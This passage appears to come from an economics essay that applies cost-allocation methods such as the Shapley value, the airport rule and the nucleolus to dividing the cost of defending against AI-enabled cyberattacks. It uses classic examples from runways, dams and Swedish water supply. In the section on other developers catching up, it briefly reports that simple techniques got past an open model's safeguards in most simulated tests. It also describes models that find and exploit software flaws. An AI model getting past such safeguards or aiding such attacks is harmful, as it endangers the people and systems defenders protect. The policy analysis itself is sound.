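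In 1985, Young replaced both additivity and the condition about parties that add nothing with a single monotonicity condition. Under this condition, if costs change so that a party's added cost to every group rises or stays the same, its payment must not fall. The Shapley value is again the only rule that satisfies this condition together with full recovery and equal treatment.

A standard method of dividing the cost of American reservoirs violates this condition. The separable costs-remaining benefits method first charges each participant its but-for share, then divides the remaining cost in proportion to how much more each would have been willing to pay. Young and colleagues tested it on the Swedish municipalities, which they had combined into six units, by supposing that the joint project overran its budget of 83.82 million kronor by 4 million. By their cost figures, the payment of the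 smallest unit, Kävlinge and Lomma, would fall from 5.62 million to about 5.46 million. Every unit's but-for share rises by 4 million, which leaves much less of the cost to divide. Under the Shapley value, each of the six units pays an equal part of the overrun, about 0.67 million.

Monotonicity is useful in a defence scheme because it also applies when a party's added costs fall. If a lab improves its safeguards so that its model adds less to the cost of some groups and no more to the cost of any other, the lab's charge must not rise. Under a levy on revenue, the charge could rise, because safer models might sell better.

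But monotonicity also requires a party's payment to stay the same when its added costs do, so the payment can depend only on those costs. This again rules out the cap. When the small deployer stops paying at 10, other companies have to cover the missing 6, although their own added costs have not changed. Monotonicity is a better argument for the Shapley value than additivity, but a legislature that wants to protect small firms has to relax monotonicity.

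### Fault and choice

The most serious objection to using the Shapley value to divide the cost of harm is that the cost function contains no information about how the parties behaved. Suppose a lab and a host were both necessary for an attack that cost 100. The lab tested its model for months and restricted who could use it, while the host ignored repeated warnings that criminals were renting its machines. The Shapley value still charges them 50 each.

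Defenders of the Shapley value can argue that an equal split is a reasonable starting point when only the costs are known. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes the value as an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects in a game. Because it did not begin as a theory of blame, it suits a defence bill better than a lawsuit. Much of the bill pays for protection against attacks that never happen, so there may be no particular attack in which to examine anyone's conduct. But this argument is only a partial answer, because investigators can often tell in advance which labs test their models and which hosts act on complaints. A rule that ignores this information needs some other justification.

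A better answer is to change what the function measures. Baier and colleagues describe a two-stage method. Investigators first score every group 1 if it was responsible for the event and 0 if it was not, then apply the Shapley value to the scores. Under a causal test, a group is responsible if it could have prevented the event from some point on, with everything else held fixed. A stricter test also requires that the group knew it could.

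In the example, the lab could have prevented the attack by withholding its model, and the host could have prevented it by refusing the customer. On the causal test, the lab, the host and the pair all score 1, so each company bears half the responsibility. If the host knew about the criminals and the lab had no way to find out, the lab scores 0 on the stricter test while the host and the pair score 1, so the host bears all the responsibility. Both tests also partly reflect choice, since a host that could not refuse the customer would score 0 on either.

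So the Shapley formula is compatible with fault, but the result now depends heavily on a yes-or-no finding, since the lab owes 50 if it knew and nothing if it didn't. Real companies usually know something, and courts are used to judging matters of degree. A weighted Shapley value can reflect degrees by splitting a joint part 70 to 30, for example, rather than equally, but it gives up equal treatment, and somebody has to justify the weights.

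### Dividing the credit for AI

Researchers have applied the Shapley value to AI many times, mostly to divide credit rather than costs. In 2019 Ghorbani and Zou used it to measure how much each training example contributed to a model's performance. With Yona, they extended the method to algorithms and also used it to assign blame. In one experiment, a program that classified people by gender worked much worse for some demographic groups than for others. Yona and colleagues attributed most of the gap to the algorithm's design and a smaller part to biased training data.

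Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, then proposed using the shares to pay copyright owners according to how much their work raised the probability that a model would produce a given output. They tested this by training versions of an image model on different combinations of paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. The artist whose style the image resembled received the largest share. In a similar test with text, European Parliament proceedings had a negative value for writing medical abstracts, which the payment rule treats as zero. The developer was not one of the parties, so Wang and colleagues suggested separately that it keep a fraction of the revenue to cover training costs.

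Later versions deal with longer supply chains. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) restricts the joining orders to those that fit the AI production pipeline, which relaxes equal treatment. *AME* (2026) divides credit among several types of contributor to an image generator, including whoever supplied the base model. It works out what a group without a base model could have produced by substituting a default such as Stable Diffusion 1.5. The credit for the base model therefore depends on which default the designers pick, much as the size of a defence bill depends on the baseline.

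A common complaint about such schemes is their cost. *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership*, a post by the campaign group RadicalxChange, says AI labs object that pricing each piece of data by methods such as the Shapley value would cost more than the data is worth. The post disputes this. Researchers usually reduce the work by sampling joining orders rather than computing them all. A defence bill with a handful of parties would need very little computing. The worse problem is that nobody can rerun 2026 without one of the labs to see how the bill would change, whereas Wang and colleagues could train a model without Monet's paintings and see what it produced.

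*AI distribution and Shapley value* (Mulligan, 2026), a summary of Mulligan's paper, applies the Shapley value to the question of what AI companies deserve to earn. Mulligan argues that people should get what they deserve, and that AI companies did not contribute some of the most important elements of their models, including the public data and part of the algorithms. He uses the Shapley value to separate the companies' contribution from everyone else's, and concludes that the income they deserve is plausibly small. His argument covers ordinary firms that use AI in production as well as frontier labs. He would redistribute the excess through a tax based on an AI system's ability, arguing that governments can observe ability in AI systems but not in human workers.

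Applied to costs, the same method charges the public as well as the companies for defence. This is awkward for anyone who infers that the companies should pay because their claim to their income is so weak. Suppose a model earns 200 and adds 100 to the defence bill, and that both the company and the public's data were necessary for it. The Shapley value credits each side with 100 of the income, which is the kind of result Mulligan wants. But it also charges each side 50 of the defence bill, so people whose writing ended up in the training data would owe half the cost of defending themselves against the model.

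Almost everyone would reject that charge, most obviously because the public never chose to build the model and could not have stopped it. That reason is sound, but it does not follow from the Shapley value, and it also raises a problem for the argument about income. If people owe nothing for a contribution they did not choose to make, a critic can ask why they deserve 100 for it.

Another option is for whoever keeps the income to bear the costs. A company that keeps all 200 would owe the full 100. If a tax had already taken half its income for the public, the company would owe 50, and the public could pay the other 50 out of the tax. This is a reasonable principle, but it ties costs to benefits received, and none of the four axioms refers to benefits.

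A tax on undeserved income would also miss the companies that make defence necessary. A developer that openly releases its model for free may have no profit to tax, even if attackers use the model widely. The maker of a highly profitable system for designing bridges might owe a great deal of tax while adding almost nothing to defence costs.

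## Charging by the level of protection each party makes necessary

A scheme could charge each company according to how strong a defence its models make necessary, instead of taxing profits. Economists worked out how to do this for runways. A large aircraft needs a longer runway than a small one, and a runway long enough for the largest aircraft serves all the others at no extra cost. The question of how to divide the cost of that runway among users with different needs is called the airport problem.

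*Cost allocation and airport problems* (Thomson, 2014) gives an example with four users, here called airlines A, B, C and D, that need runways costing 2, 3, 6 and 7 respectively. The airport builds the one that costs 7. Under the airport rule, all the airlines that need a given stretch of runway split its cost equally.

| Stretch of runway | Cost | A pays | B pays | C pays | D pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
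| Needed by all four | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Needed by B, C and D | 1 | | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Needed by C and D | 3 | | | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Needed by D alone | 1 | | | | 1.00 |
| Total | 7 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 2.33 | 3.33 |

For the general formula, number the n parties from the smallest need to the largest, and let c_i be the cost of the runway that party i needs. Party i pays

x_i = c_1/n + (c_2 − c_1)/(n − 1) + … + (c_i − c_{i−1})/(n − i + 1).

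Each numerator is the cost of the next stretch, and its denominator is the number of parties that need that stretch. Thomson remarks that people new to the problem often come up with this rule themselves. He also cites work by Aadland and Kolpin, who describe it as the standard way to divide the cost of irrigation ditches, where ranchers farther from the headgate need a longer stretch of ditch.

### Why the airport rule gives the Shapley value

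The airport rule is older than its connection with game theory. Baker and Associates discussed it in a 1965 report to an association of local airlines. Littlechild and Owen (1973), in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, then showed that it produces exactly the Shapley value whenever the cost of a group equals the cost of its largest member:

c(S) = the largest c_i among the members of S.

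To prove this, suppose the parties join in some order, each paying the cost it adds. The first party that needs a given stretch pays its full cost, and later parties use it for free. If k parties need the stretch, each is the first of them to join in 1/k of the possible orders, so on average each pays 1/k of its cost. Parties that don't need the stretch never pay for it. Adding up each party's average payments for all the stretches gives the airport rule.

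Dubey (1982) reached the same answer in *The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees* by listing properties that a division of runway costs ought to have and proving that only the Shapley value has them all.

With 20 companies, investigators need only 20 costs for the airport rule, one for each company, whereas the general Shapley formula may require about a million.

### Birmingham Airport

Littlechild and Thompson (1977), in *Aircraft Landing Fees*, applied these ideas to Birmingham Airport for 1968–69. They argued that congestion, which concerned most writers on airport pricing, was negligible at most airports. They proposed treating the runway like a club whose members share the common costs of building it, and derived rules of thumb for landing fees from the Shapley value and the nucleolus.

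The data cover 13,572 aircraft movements by 11 types of aircraft, and AirportProblems' *Birmingham Airport data* (2025) reproduces them for users of a statistics package. If each movement is a party, the number of possible groups has more than 4,000 digits. The airport rule needs only the runway cost for each type and the number of movements each type made. Littlechild and Thompson believed theirs was the largest numerical application of game theory up to that time.

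Counting movements makes the rule expensive for rare users with large needs. Suppose that small aircraft make 990 movements and need a runway costing 1,000, while large aircraft make 10 movements and need one costing 1,200. All 1,000 movements share the first 1,000, so each is charged 1. The 10 large-aircraft movements also share the extra 200, so each of them is charged 21 in total. If the operators of the large aircraft would rather land elsewhere than pay 21, the airport should probably build the shorter runway. Littlechild and Thompson considered this problem, and their data include the estimated cost of diverting each type of aircraft.

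Before a new model is released, a regulator dividing a defence bill could similarly ask whether the developer would pay for the extra defence spending the model forces on everyone else. If that spending is 200 and the developer would not pay it, the release probably costs society more than it is worth, unless users gain much more from the model than the developer can charge them. After the release, the defenders have to spend the 200 whatever the answer.

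### Other ideas of a fair charge

Under the airport rule, fairness means that everyone who uses the same stretch of runway pays equally for it. Thomson compares this rule with several based on other ideas of fairness.

| Rule | A (needs 2) | B (needs 3) | C (needs 6) | D (needs 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport rule | 0.50 | 0.83 | 2.33 | 3.33 |
| Constrained equal contributions | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
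| Extra level only | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Constrained proportional | 0.78 | 1.17 | 2.33 | 2.72 |
| Constrained equal benefits | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

**Constrained equal contributions** makes the total payments as equal as possible without charging any group more than its own runway would cost. An equal split would be 1.75 each, but A and B would then pay 3.50 for a runway they could build for 3. They therefore pay 1.50 each, and C and D split the remaining 4.

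Under **extra level only** (Thomson calls it sequential full contributions), the airlines join from smallest to largest, and each pays only for the runway it adds. The idea is that nobody should have to help pay for something smaller users needed anyway.

The **constrained proportional** rule charges in proportion to need, with the same protection for groups. The **constrained equal benefits** rule makes each airline's saving from not building alone as equal as possible without paying anyone to join. C and D save 3 each. A and B pay nothing, so A saves 2 and B saves 3.

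The last idea is hard to apply to a shared harm, because a lab would never have bought the defence itself and so saves nothing by sharing the cost. Limiting what a group pays still makes sense, since a group of labs can fairly object to paying more than the cost of the defence it would have made necessary on its own.

Suppose D buys bigger aircraft and needs a runway costing 9. Under the airport rule, D pays the extra 2 and nobody else's charge changes. Under constrained equal contributions, C and D now pay 3 each, so C pays 1 more because of D's decision. A trailing AI lab would reasonably object to paying more every time the leading lab pulled further ahead.

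Suppose instead that C's need rises from 6 to 7, matching D's. Under the airport rule, C's charge rises from 2.33 to 2.83. Under constrained equal contributions, it stays at 2. If each party pays only for its extra level, C's charge falls from 3 to 2, because C and D now split the last 4 between them. A company could therefore cut its bill by making its model more dangerous, which seems enough to disqualify that rule for AI.

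### From runway length to levels of defence

To apply the airport rule to AI, officials would rank the levels of defence that models make necessary. The lowest level might protect against models that help beginners carry out known attacks. A higher level would protect against models that find new flaws, and the top level against models that can break into a whole network on their own. Each company's c_i would be the cost of the defences needed if only its models existed. A system for designing bridges would make no defence necessary, so its maker would pay nothing.

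A rough scale of this kind already exists. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its shorter cyber tasks into four levels of difficulty, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*. The easiest tasks suit someone technical with little security knowledge, such as a data analyst, and the hardest suit experts with at least ten years' experience. These levels describe what a model can do, so somebody would still have to work out what it costs to defend against a model at each level.

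The airport rule also works only for parties that could each have caused the cost without the others. If an attack needs both a developer and a host, neither would cause any cost alone, so the rule would put the bill at zero, and no assignment of levels can fix this. The rule therefore suits dividing costs among developers whose models can replace one another, after another method has settled what developers owe as a group. It can serve as the second stage of the Owen value. If developers and hosts are both necessary and each group owes half the bill, the developers can divide their half by the airport rule.

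### Capability has several dimensions

Runways can be compared by length alone, but a model can be strong in one area and weak in another. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Open-weight models*, a page collecting its findings, that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months overall, six to seven months on cyber, and about seven months on reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture.

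Using a separate ladder for each type of defence solves part of this problem. Suppose a lab's models require spending 6 on cyber defence and 1 on DNA screening, while an open releaser's require 4 and 3. Each company alone would cause a bill of 7, so a single scale would rank them equally and put the total bill at 7. The true bill is 9, because defenders need to spend 6 on cyber defence and 3 on screening. Applying the airport rule to each ladder and adding the results charges each company 4.50.

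Separate ladders don't help when an attack combines abilities. In an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, Epoch AI points out that an attacker has to find a weakness and then build an exploit for it. If one company's model is good only at finding weaknesses and another's only at building exploits, neither alone would add much to defence costs. Together they resemble the lab and the host, and officials would need the general Shapley formula to divide that part of the bill. This problem may matter less as single models become good at both.

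### Costs that grow with use

In the basic airport problem, the number of landings doesn't affect what the runway costs. Some defence spending is similar, since software makers write a patch once whether it prevents ten attacks or ten thousand. But incident responders have more work when there are more attacks, and a weak, cheap model might cause more of them than a strong, expensive one. AISI estimated that one long attempt to attack its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's open V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with the DeepSeek model, although each would be less likely to get far.

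Airports deal with this by charging for some things separately. The Birmingham data include the runway's capital cost and a maintenance cost per movement, and the package's example divides the capital cost, then adds maintenance to each movement's charge. Oxera's *Pricing signals at airports* (2018) mentions a runway damage charge at Dublin and different peak and off-peak landing charges at Luton. A defence scheme could likewise divide the cost of patching by level of protection and the cost of incident response by the number of attacks that used each company's models.

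This is harder when the two kinds of cost interact. Once response teams are at capacity, each new attack delays help for everyone else, and the cost of a level of protection starts to depend on how many companies use it. Thomson lists such crowding among possible extensions of the theory.

Officials would also have to decide whether volume should affect the charge for the runway itself. At Birmingham each aircraft movement counted as a separate party, so an airline that landed often paid more than one that landed once. If each AI company counted as one party, a tiny developer would pay as much as a giant with the same capability. Thomson describes a weighted version that divides the cost of each stretch of runway in proportion to stated weights, which could be based on usage. Usage would be difficult to measure, because nobody can count how often people run a downloaded model on their own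 machines.

### When other developers catch up

Unlike aircraft, AI models also change rank over time. The model that needs the strongest defence in January may be matched by several others by summer. Researchers have made several estimates of how long open models take to catch up with closed ones.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged the leading model by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. The lag would rise to six months if the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than the leading model's. Epoch thinks its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and labs do not always release their best models.

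AISI, which looked only at cyber capabilities, found that GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a model released almost seven months earlier. Most open models AISI tested in 2025 had trailed closed ones by six to ten months. The US government's CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release, but found it was still significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models.

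AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open models would match the large jump made by Mythos Preview in April. It seems not to have taken very long. Writing for Anthropic about five months after the company announced Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was also strong at building complete exploits by itself. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a slightly longer lag for the same model on Epoch's cyber index. Four to seven months is a reasonable range for now, though it is based on only a handful of models.

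The airport rule can deal with latecomers by treating time as the length of the runway. Suppose the top level of defence costs 1 a month. One lab alone makes it necessary for the first four months of the year, then three other labs catch up and all four make it necessary for the remaining eight. The first lab pays the full 4 for the first four months. The four labs split the remaining 8 equally, so the first lab pays 6 in total and the others pay 2 each.

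These payments are the same as for a runway where three airlines need a length costing 8 and one needs a length costing 12. If each company paid only for its extra level, the three followers would split the 8 and the lab would pay only 4. Constrained equal contributions gives the same result. Under both rules, the lab would pay nothing for the eight months when it shared the top level, so the airport rule looks fairer here.

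The lab's charge depends heavily on the lag. With a lag of L months, it pays

L + (12 − L)/4.

The leader's charge is 6 at four months and 8.25 at seven months, while each follower's charge falls from 2 to 1.25. The difference between AISI's two tests of a single model can therefore move 2.25 of a bill of 12 from the followers to the leader.

The leader will also have advanced further by the time the others catch up. Suppose the lab releases a stronger model in month five, which adds another level costing 1 a month, and the others reach that level in month nine. The lab pays 4 for the months when it is alone on the new level and 1 for its share of the last four months. Its total rises to 11 out of 20, and the others pay 3 each.

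All of these figures assume that the cost recurs every month. If defenders instead spend the whole 12 on one round of repairs that any of the four companies would have made necessary on its own within the year, each should pay 3. Some of the real cost is one-off in this way. Fasano and colleagues say that the restricted release of Mythos Preview allowed trusted defenders to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before malicious actors had similar models. A fix for one of those flaws also protects against GLM-5.3.

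The restricted release raises a more basic difficulty, because capability alone doesn't determine how much defence a model makes necessary. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so the comparison calls for some caution, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of the earlier open models.

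Suppose the lab's safeguards reduce the defence its model requires to 0.25 a month, while the three followers' unguarded models require the full 1. The bill falls to 9 because the first four months cost less. The lab pays 1.50 and the followers pay 2.50 each, although the lab built the first and most capable model. A lab should get such a large discount only if its safeguards work. A closed model can also do damage before its release, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

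## Making sure no group is overcharged

Companies that have to pay a shared bill will compare what they pay. Three labs might each accept their own share, then find that together they are paying more than they can justify. The core provides a check on what groups pay in total. The Shapley value and the airport rule build each party's share from added costs, but neither formula includes such a check.

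Write x(S) for the total that the members of group S pay. For a shared facility, a division is in the core if no group pays more than the cost of serving that group alone:

x(S) ≤ c(S), for every group S.

Take the three municipalities that can build a joint waterworks for $10.6 million. A could build its own for 6.5, so it should pay no more than that. A and B could build a plant for two for 10.3, so together they should pay no more than 10.3. That leaves at least 0.3 for C, which is exactly what C adds to the cost of serving the other two. The same subtraction works for any group, so the condition has an equivalent form:

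x(S) ≥ c(N) − c(N without S), for every group S.

No group pays more than its own cost if and only if every group pays at least what it adds to the total cost. In this case, A must pay between 5.3 and 6.5, B between 2.6 and 4.2, and C between 0.3 and 1.5. The Shapley shares of 6.03, 3.53 and 1.03 fall within these ranges. Dividing the cost by population would charge A 7.07, which is above its limit of 6.5.

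### The core of a shared harm

Suppose a lab acting alone would make 40 of defence spending necessary, and so would a host. Together they make 100 necessary, because the host's customers can do more damage with the lab's model. Under the facility test neither could pay more than 40, and 20 would remain unpaid. For a harm of this kind the inequalities have to point the other way:

x(S) ≥ c(S), or equivalently x(S) ≤ c(N) − c(N without S).

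A split is in the core if no group pays less than the cost it would have caused alone and no group pays more than its removal would save. Under these conditions, the lab and the host should each pay between 40 and 60. If neither could have caused any cost alone, as with the indispensable lab and host, every split of the 100 is in the core, even one where a single party pays everything, so the core doesn't narrow the choice.

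The direction reverses only if the parties make each other's harm worse. Suppose two open releasers publish similar models, and either model alone would require the same 100 of patching. Under the reversed test, each would have to pay at least 100, even though the total bill is only 100. The facility version is right here, since neither company should pay more than the 100 it would have caused by itself. A real defence bill would include both shared costs like these and costs that rise because the parties worsen each other's harm, so somebody would have to separate the two before applying either test.

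### When every division leaves some group with a complaint

The core is sometimes empty, meaning no division of the cost satisfies every group. Suppose an incident-response team costs 60 for one host and 80 for two, but 130 for three, because the third host requires a night shift. Sharing one team is still cheapest, since a team for two and another for one would cost 140. But each pair of hosts can insist on paying at most 80, the cost of hiring its own team, so the payments of the three pairs can add up to at most 240. That sum counts each host twice, so it would have to be 260, twice the bill, to cover the cost.

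Lemaire's *An Application of Game Theory* gives a general test for three parties who save by joining together. The core exists only if the costs of the three pairs add up to at least twice the cost of serving everyone. The municipalities pass, because their pair costs total 23.6 and twice the cost of serving everyone is 21.2. Young and colleagues describe a larger case in which no core exists. Seven users save 63 by cooperating, and any five of them could save 48 on their own. However the seven divide the 63, the five who gain least get at most 45, so they would save more by themselves.

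Lemaire reports that if each newcomer adds less to the cost the larger the group it joins, the core always exists and the Shapley value always lies inside it. Runway costs satisfy this condition. For harm, if a party's added cost never falls as the group it joins gets larger, the Shapley value passes the reversed test.

That condition fails when parties can replace each other. Suppose attackers need any two of three companies' models, and the resulting defence bill is 100. No company alone causes any of the cost, so each would pay zero under the facility test. Under the reversed test, each pair would have to pay the full 100, because any pair is enough to cause it, and the three companies would then pay at least 150 in total. Neither total can equal the bill of 100, so both versions of the core are empty.

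### Minimising the strongest objection

The nucleolus gives a single division whether the core contains many divisions or none. David Schmeidler introduced it in 1969. A group's saving is c(S) − x(S), the cost of a facility for that group alone minus what the group pays under the division. The smaller the saving, the stronger the group's objection, and a group with a negative saving would be better off leaving. The nucleolus is the division that makes the smallest saving as large as possible. If several divisions tie, it is the one among them that makes the next smallest saving as large as possible, and so on until only one is left.

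For the three municipalities the calculation is short.

1. Separate waterworks would cost 12.2 and the joint project costs 10.6, so the individual savings of A, B and C must add up to 1.6. The smallest of the three can therefore be at most 0.53.
2. Only one division reaches 0.53, the one in which each municipality saves exactly that. A pays 5.97, B pays 3.67 and C pays 0.97.
3. The pairs might still have stronger objections, so their savings need checking too.

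| Group | Own cost | Pays | Saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5 | 5.97 | 0.53 |
| B | 4.2 | 3.67 | 0.53 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| A and B | 10.3 | 9.63 | 0.67 |
| A and C | 8.0 | 6.93 | 1.07 |
| B and C | 5.3 | 4.63 | 0.67 |

Every pair saves more than 0.53, so this is the nucleolus.

Under the nucleolus, B pays 0.13 more than under the Shapley value, and A and C each pay 0.07 less. Under the Shapley value, B gets credit for being the only municipality that can save money with either neighbour. The nucleolus depends only on the groups with the strongest objections, which here are the single municipalities, so B's usefulness in pairs doesn't affect its share.

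Airlines A, B, C and D, which need runways costing 2, 3, 6 and 7, provide a second check. The runway costs 7 with or without A, so the other three airlines save exactly what A pays. In the same way, the three airlines other than B save what B pays. A and B together save 3 minus their payments. These three savings add up to 3, so the smallest can be at most 1, and it reaches 1 only if A and B pay 1 each. C and D then have to cover the remaining 5, and there is a tie between several ways of splitting it. The group without C saves whatever C pays, and the group without D saves 4 minus that amount. The smaller of these two savings is largest when C pays 2 and D pays 3.

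The nucleolus is therefore 1, 1, 2 and 3, compared with 0.50, 0.83, 2.33 and 3.33 under the airport rule. A pays twice as much under the nucleolus because the other three would otherwise gain only 0.50 from its presence. Charging A more for this reason is sensible if the others might exclude it, but the small gain is a poor reason to charge a small AI developer half the cost of a level of defence that three bigger developers also make necessary.

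Two variants of the nucleolus measure objections differently. The weak nucleolus divides a group's saving by its number of members, which results in charges of 6.10, 3.40 and 1.10 for municipalities A, B and C. The proportional nucleolus compares the extra amount a group saves in the joint project with what it could have saved by itself. The charges are then 6.50, 2.60 and 1.50, so B receives the entire saving of 1.6. Young and colleagues explain that B in effect has a veto, because A and C can save nothing without it.

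### Dams on the Tennessee River

Engineers used early versions of these ideas before game theorists named them. In the 1930s the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US federal agency, had to divide the cost of its dams among purposes such as navigation, flood control and electricity. *Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems* (Tijs and Driessen, 1986) describes two of the methods the agency considered. Both begin by charging each purpose its but-for share, which the engineers called its separable cost.

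The three municipalities' but-for shares are 5.3, 2.6 and 0.3, which leaves 2.4 to divide. Under the equal charge method, each pays another 0.8, for totals of 6.10, 3.40 and 1.10. The alternative cost avoided method divides the 2.4 in proportion to what each would still save compared with building alone. Those savings are 1.2, 1.6 and 1.2, so the totals are 6.02, 3.56 and 1.02.

The separable costs-remaining benefits method modifies the second method by replacing a participant's cost of building alone with their benefit from the project when the benefit is smaller. For example, a participant would not pay 6.5 to build a waterworks worth 5.8 to them, so the calculation uses 5.8.

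Young and colleagues credit Ransmeier's 1942 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority with stating the core's requirement, both for single participants and for groups. Lemaire goes further and finds early forms of the core and the nucleolus there. Heaney and Straffin (1981) later examined the connection from a game theory perspective in *Game theory and the Tennessee Valley Authority*.

With six participants, the engineers' methods need only 13 cost estimates, for each participant alone, each group of five, and all six together. The Shapley value and the nucleolus may require estimates for all 63 possible combinations of participants. But as Tijs and Driessen point out, a method that ignores the groups of two to four cannot guarantee a division in the core.

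### Water for southern Sweden

Young and colleagues tested seven methods on the water supply of the 18 Swedish municipalities. They designed a system to meet the growth in demand that planners in 1970 had forecast for 1980. Several municipalities were already planning an 80-kilometre tunnel to a lake outside the region, but it would not supply water until the late 1980s. They therefore considered only larger pipelines from two nearby lakes and more use of groundwater.

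Eighteen municipalities can form 262,143 possible groups, far too many to cost one by one, so the researchers combined them into six units based on past associations, geography, existing pipes and the natural routes for new ones. The Helsingborg unit, for example, combined three municipalities already connected to Lake Ringsjön with a fourth on the main route. The researchers warned that dividing the cost among the units first, and then within each unit, might give a different answer from treating all 18 municipalities separately.

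They then estimated the cheapest way to supply each of the 63 groups of units. They used standard engineering formulas to calculate the cost of pipes, pumps and electricity, choosing the pipe diameter that minimised the annual total. Detailed figures for some treatment processes were missing, so they estimated treatment costs from the data they had. They also assumed that water would arrive at the same pressure whatever its source, which let them leave out local distribution.

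Lund was close to both lakes but owned neither supply system, so supplying itself would have been expensive. The Helsingborg and Malmö units owned the two systems, and Helsingborg's had more spare capacity. Estimated costs for Helsingborg, Kävlinge and Lund were 43.87 million kronor separately and 27.26 million together. For all six units, they were 108.61 million separately and 83.82 million together.

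This table gives each unit's share in millions of kronor, with the name of one municipality standing for the whole unit.

| Method | Ängelholm | Helsingborg | Kävlinge | Lund | Malmö | Trelleborg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By population | 10.13 | 21.00 | 3.19 | 8.22 | 34.22 | 7.07 |
| By demand | 13.07 | 16.01 | 7.30 | 6.87 | 28.48 | 12.08 |
| Separable costs-remaining benefits | 19.54 | 13.28 | 5.62 | 10.90 | 16.66 | 17.82 |
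| Shapley value | 20.01 | 10.71 | 6.61 | 10.37 | 16.94 | 19.18 |
| Nucleolus | 20.35 | 12.06 | 5.00 | 8.61 | 18.32 | 19.49 |
| Weak nucleolus | 20.03 | 12.52 | 3.94 | 9.07 | 18.54 | 19.71 |
| Proportional nucleolus | 20.36 | 12.46 | 3.52 | 8.67 | 18.82 | 19.99 |
| *Cost of building alone* | 21.95 | 17.08 | 10.91 | 15.88 | 20.81 | 21.98 |
| *But-for share* | 17.36 | 9.85 | 0.82 | 6.40 | 12.89 | 14.06 |

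The two simple proportional methods do worst at meeting the conditions of the core. Both charge Malmö far more than it would pay alone and charge Ängelholm and Trelleborg less than they add to the cost. Those two units have few people but lie far from the lakes.

The Shapley value and the separable costs method fail less obviously, because they overcharge a group without charging any single unit more than it would pay alone. Helsingborg, Kävlinge and Lund could supply themselves for 27.26 million, but the Shapley value charges them 27.69 million together and the separable costs method charges them 29.80 million. The three versions of the nucleolus always give a division in the core when one exists.

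The second test was that nobody should pay less because the total cost has risen. The separable costs method failed this test with the 4 million overrun.

| Method | Who pays too much to satisfy the core | Whose share falls after the overrun |
|---|---|---|
| By population | Malmö; Helsingborg | Nobody's |
| By demand | Malmö | Nobody's |
| Separable costs-remaining benefits | Helsingborg, Kävlinge and Lund together | Kävlinge's |
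| Shapley value | Helsingborg, Kävlinge and Lund together | Nobody's |
| Nucleolus | Nobody | Kävlinge's |
| Weak nucleolus | Nobody | Nobody's |
| Proportional nucleolus | Nobody | Nobody's |

Under the nucleolus, the overrun lowers Kävlinge's share from 5.00 to 4.51 million. A higher total changes which groups have the strongest objections, and meeting those objections can mean charging another group less. By the study's figures, the overrun also empties the core. A core allocation would have to charge Ängelholm and Helsingborg at least what each adds to the new total, 21.36 million and 13.85 million. Together they would pay at least 35.21 million, but the two could still build together for 34.69 million.

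Of the two remaining methods, the weak nucleolus spreads an overrun equally, as the Shapley value does, and can give money to a participant that contributes no savings to any group. The proportional nucleolus divides an overrun according to how much each participant saves by taking part. Kävlinge, which saves 7.39 million, would bear 1.20 million of the extra cost, and Ängelholm, which saves 1.59 million, would bear 0.25 million. Young and colleagues therefore found the proportional nucleolus the most attractive of the game-theory methods.

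Lemaire also recommended the proportional nucleolus, but one of his examples is a reason for caution. Three insurers need an expert to inspect damaged cars in three Yugoslav towns. One round trip of 1,500 kilometres replaces separate trips totalling 2,400. The proportional nucleolus charges the first insurer for 1,000 kilometres, the second for none and the third for 500, although inspecting the second insurer's car alone would have taken 900. As with municipality B, the other two can save nothing without the second insurer.

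When the proportional nucleolus divides a harm rather than a gain, the large share it gives an indispensable party becomes a large charge. If two hosts can each do extra damage only with the same lab's model, the method can charge the lab for all of that extra damage. This makes it a risky choice for dividing a defence bill.

In practice the planners divided the cost by population. *Sharing Costs Fairly* (1981), a summary for officials from IIASA, the research institute that published the study, says the planners lacked the information for anything fairer and that population may have been the best practicable choice. By the study's figures, Malmö would pay 34.22 million for water it could have supplied itself for 20.81 million.

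Young and colleagues accepted simple proportional division where the participants agree that the criterion is fair and nobody disputes the numbers. They even preferred it to the separable costs method. A division by population is easier to check than the nucleolus, because anyone can look up the population figures and few officials could verify a nucleolus calculation. AI companies would have more trouble agreeing on a criterion, since dividing by revenue would favour labs that give their models away and dividing by number of users would favour labs with a few large customers.

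### Whether the core matters when nobody can leave

The core appeals to parties that are free to refuse to join. IIASA reports a trial in which officials from the six Swedish units made sealed bids to join the project, each knowing only their own unit's demand. Within ten rounds, their bids were a fraction of one percent away from a division in the core. A lab that owes part of a defence bill by law cannot refuse, so one could argue that overcharging is no longer a strong objection for it to raise.

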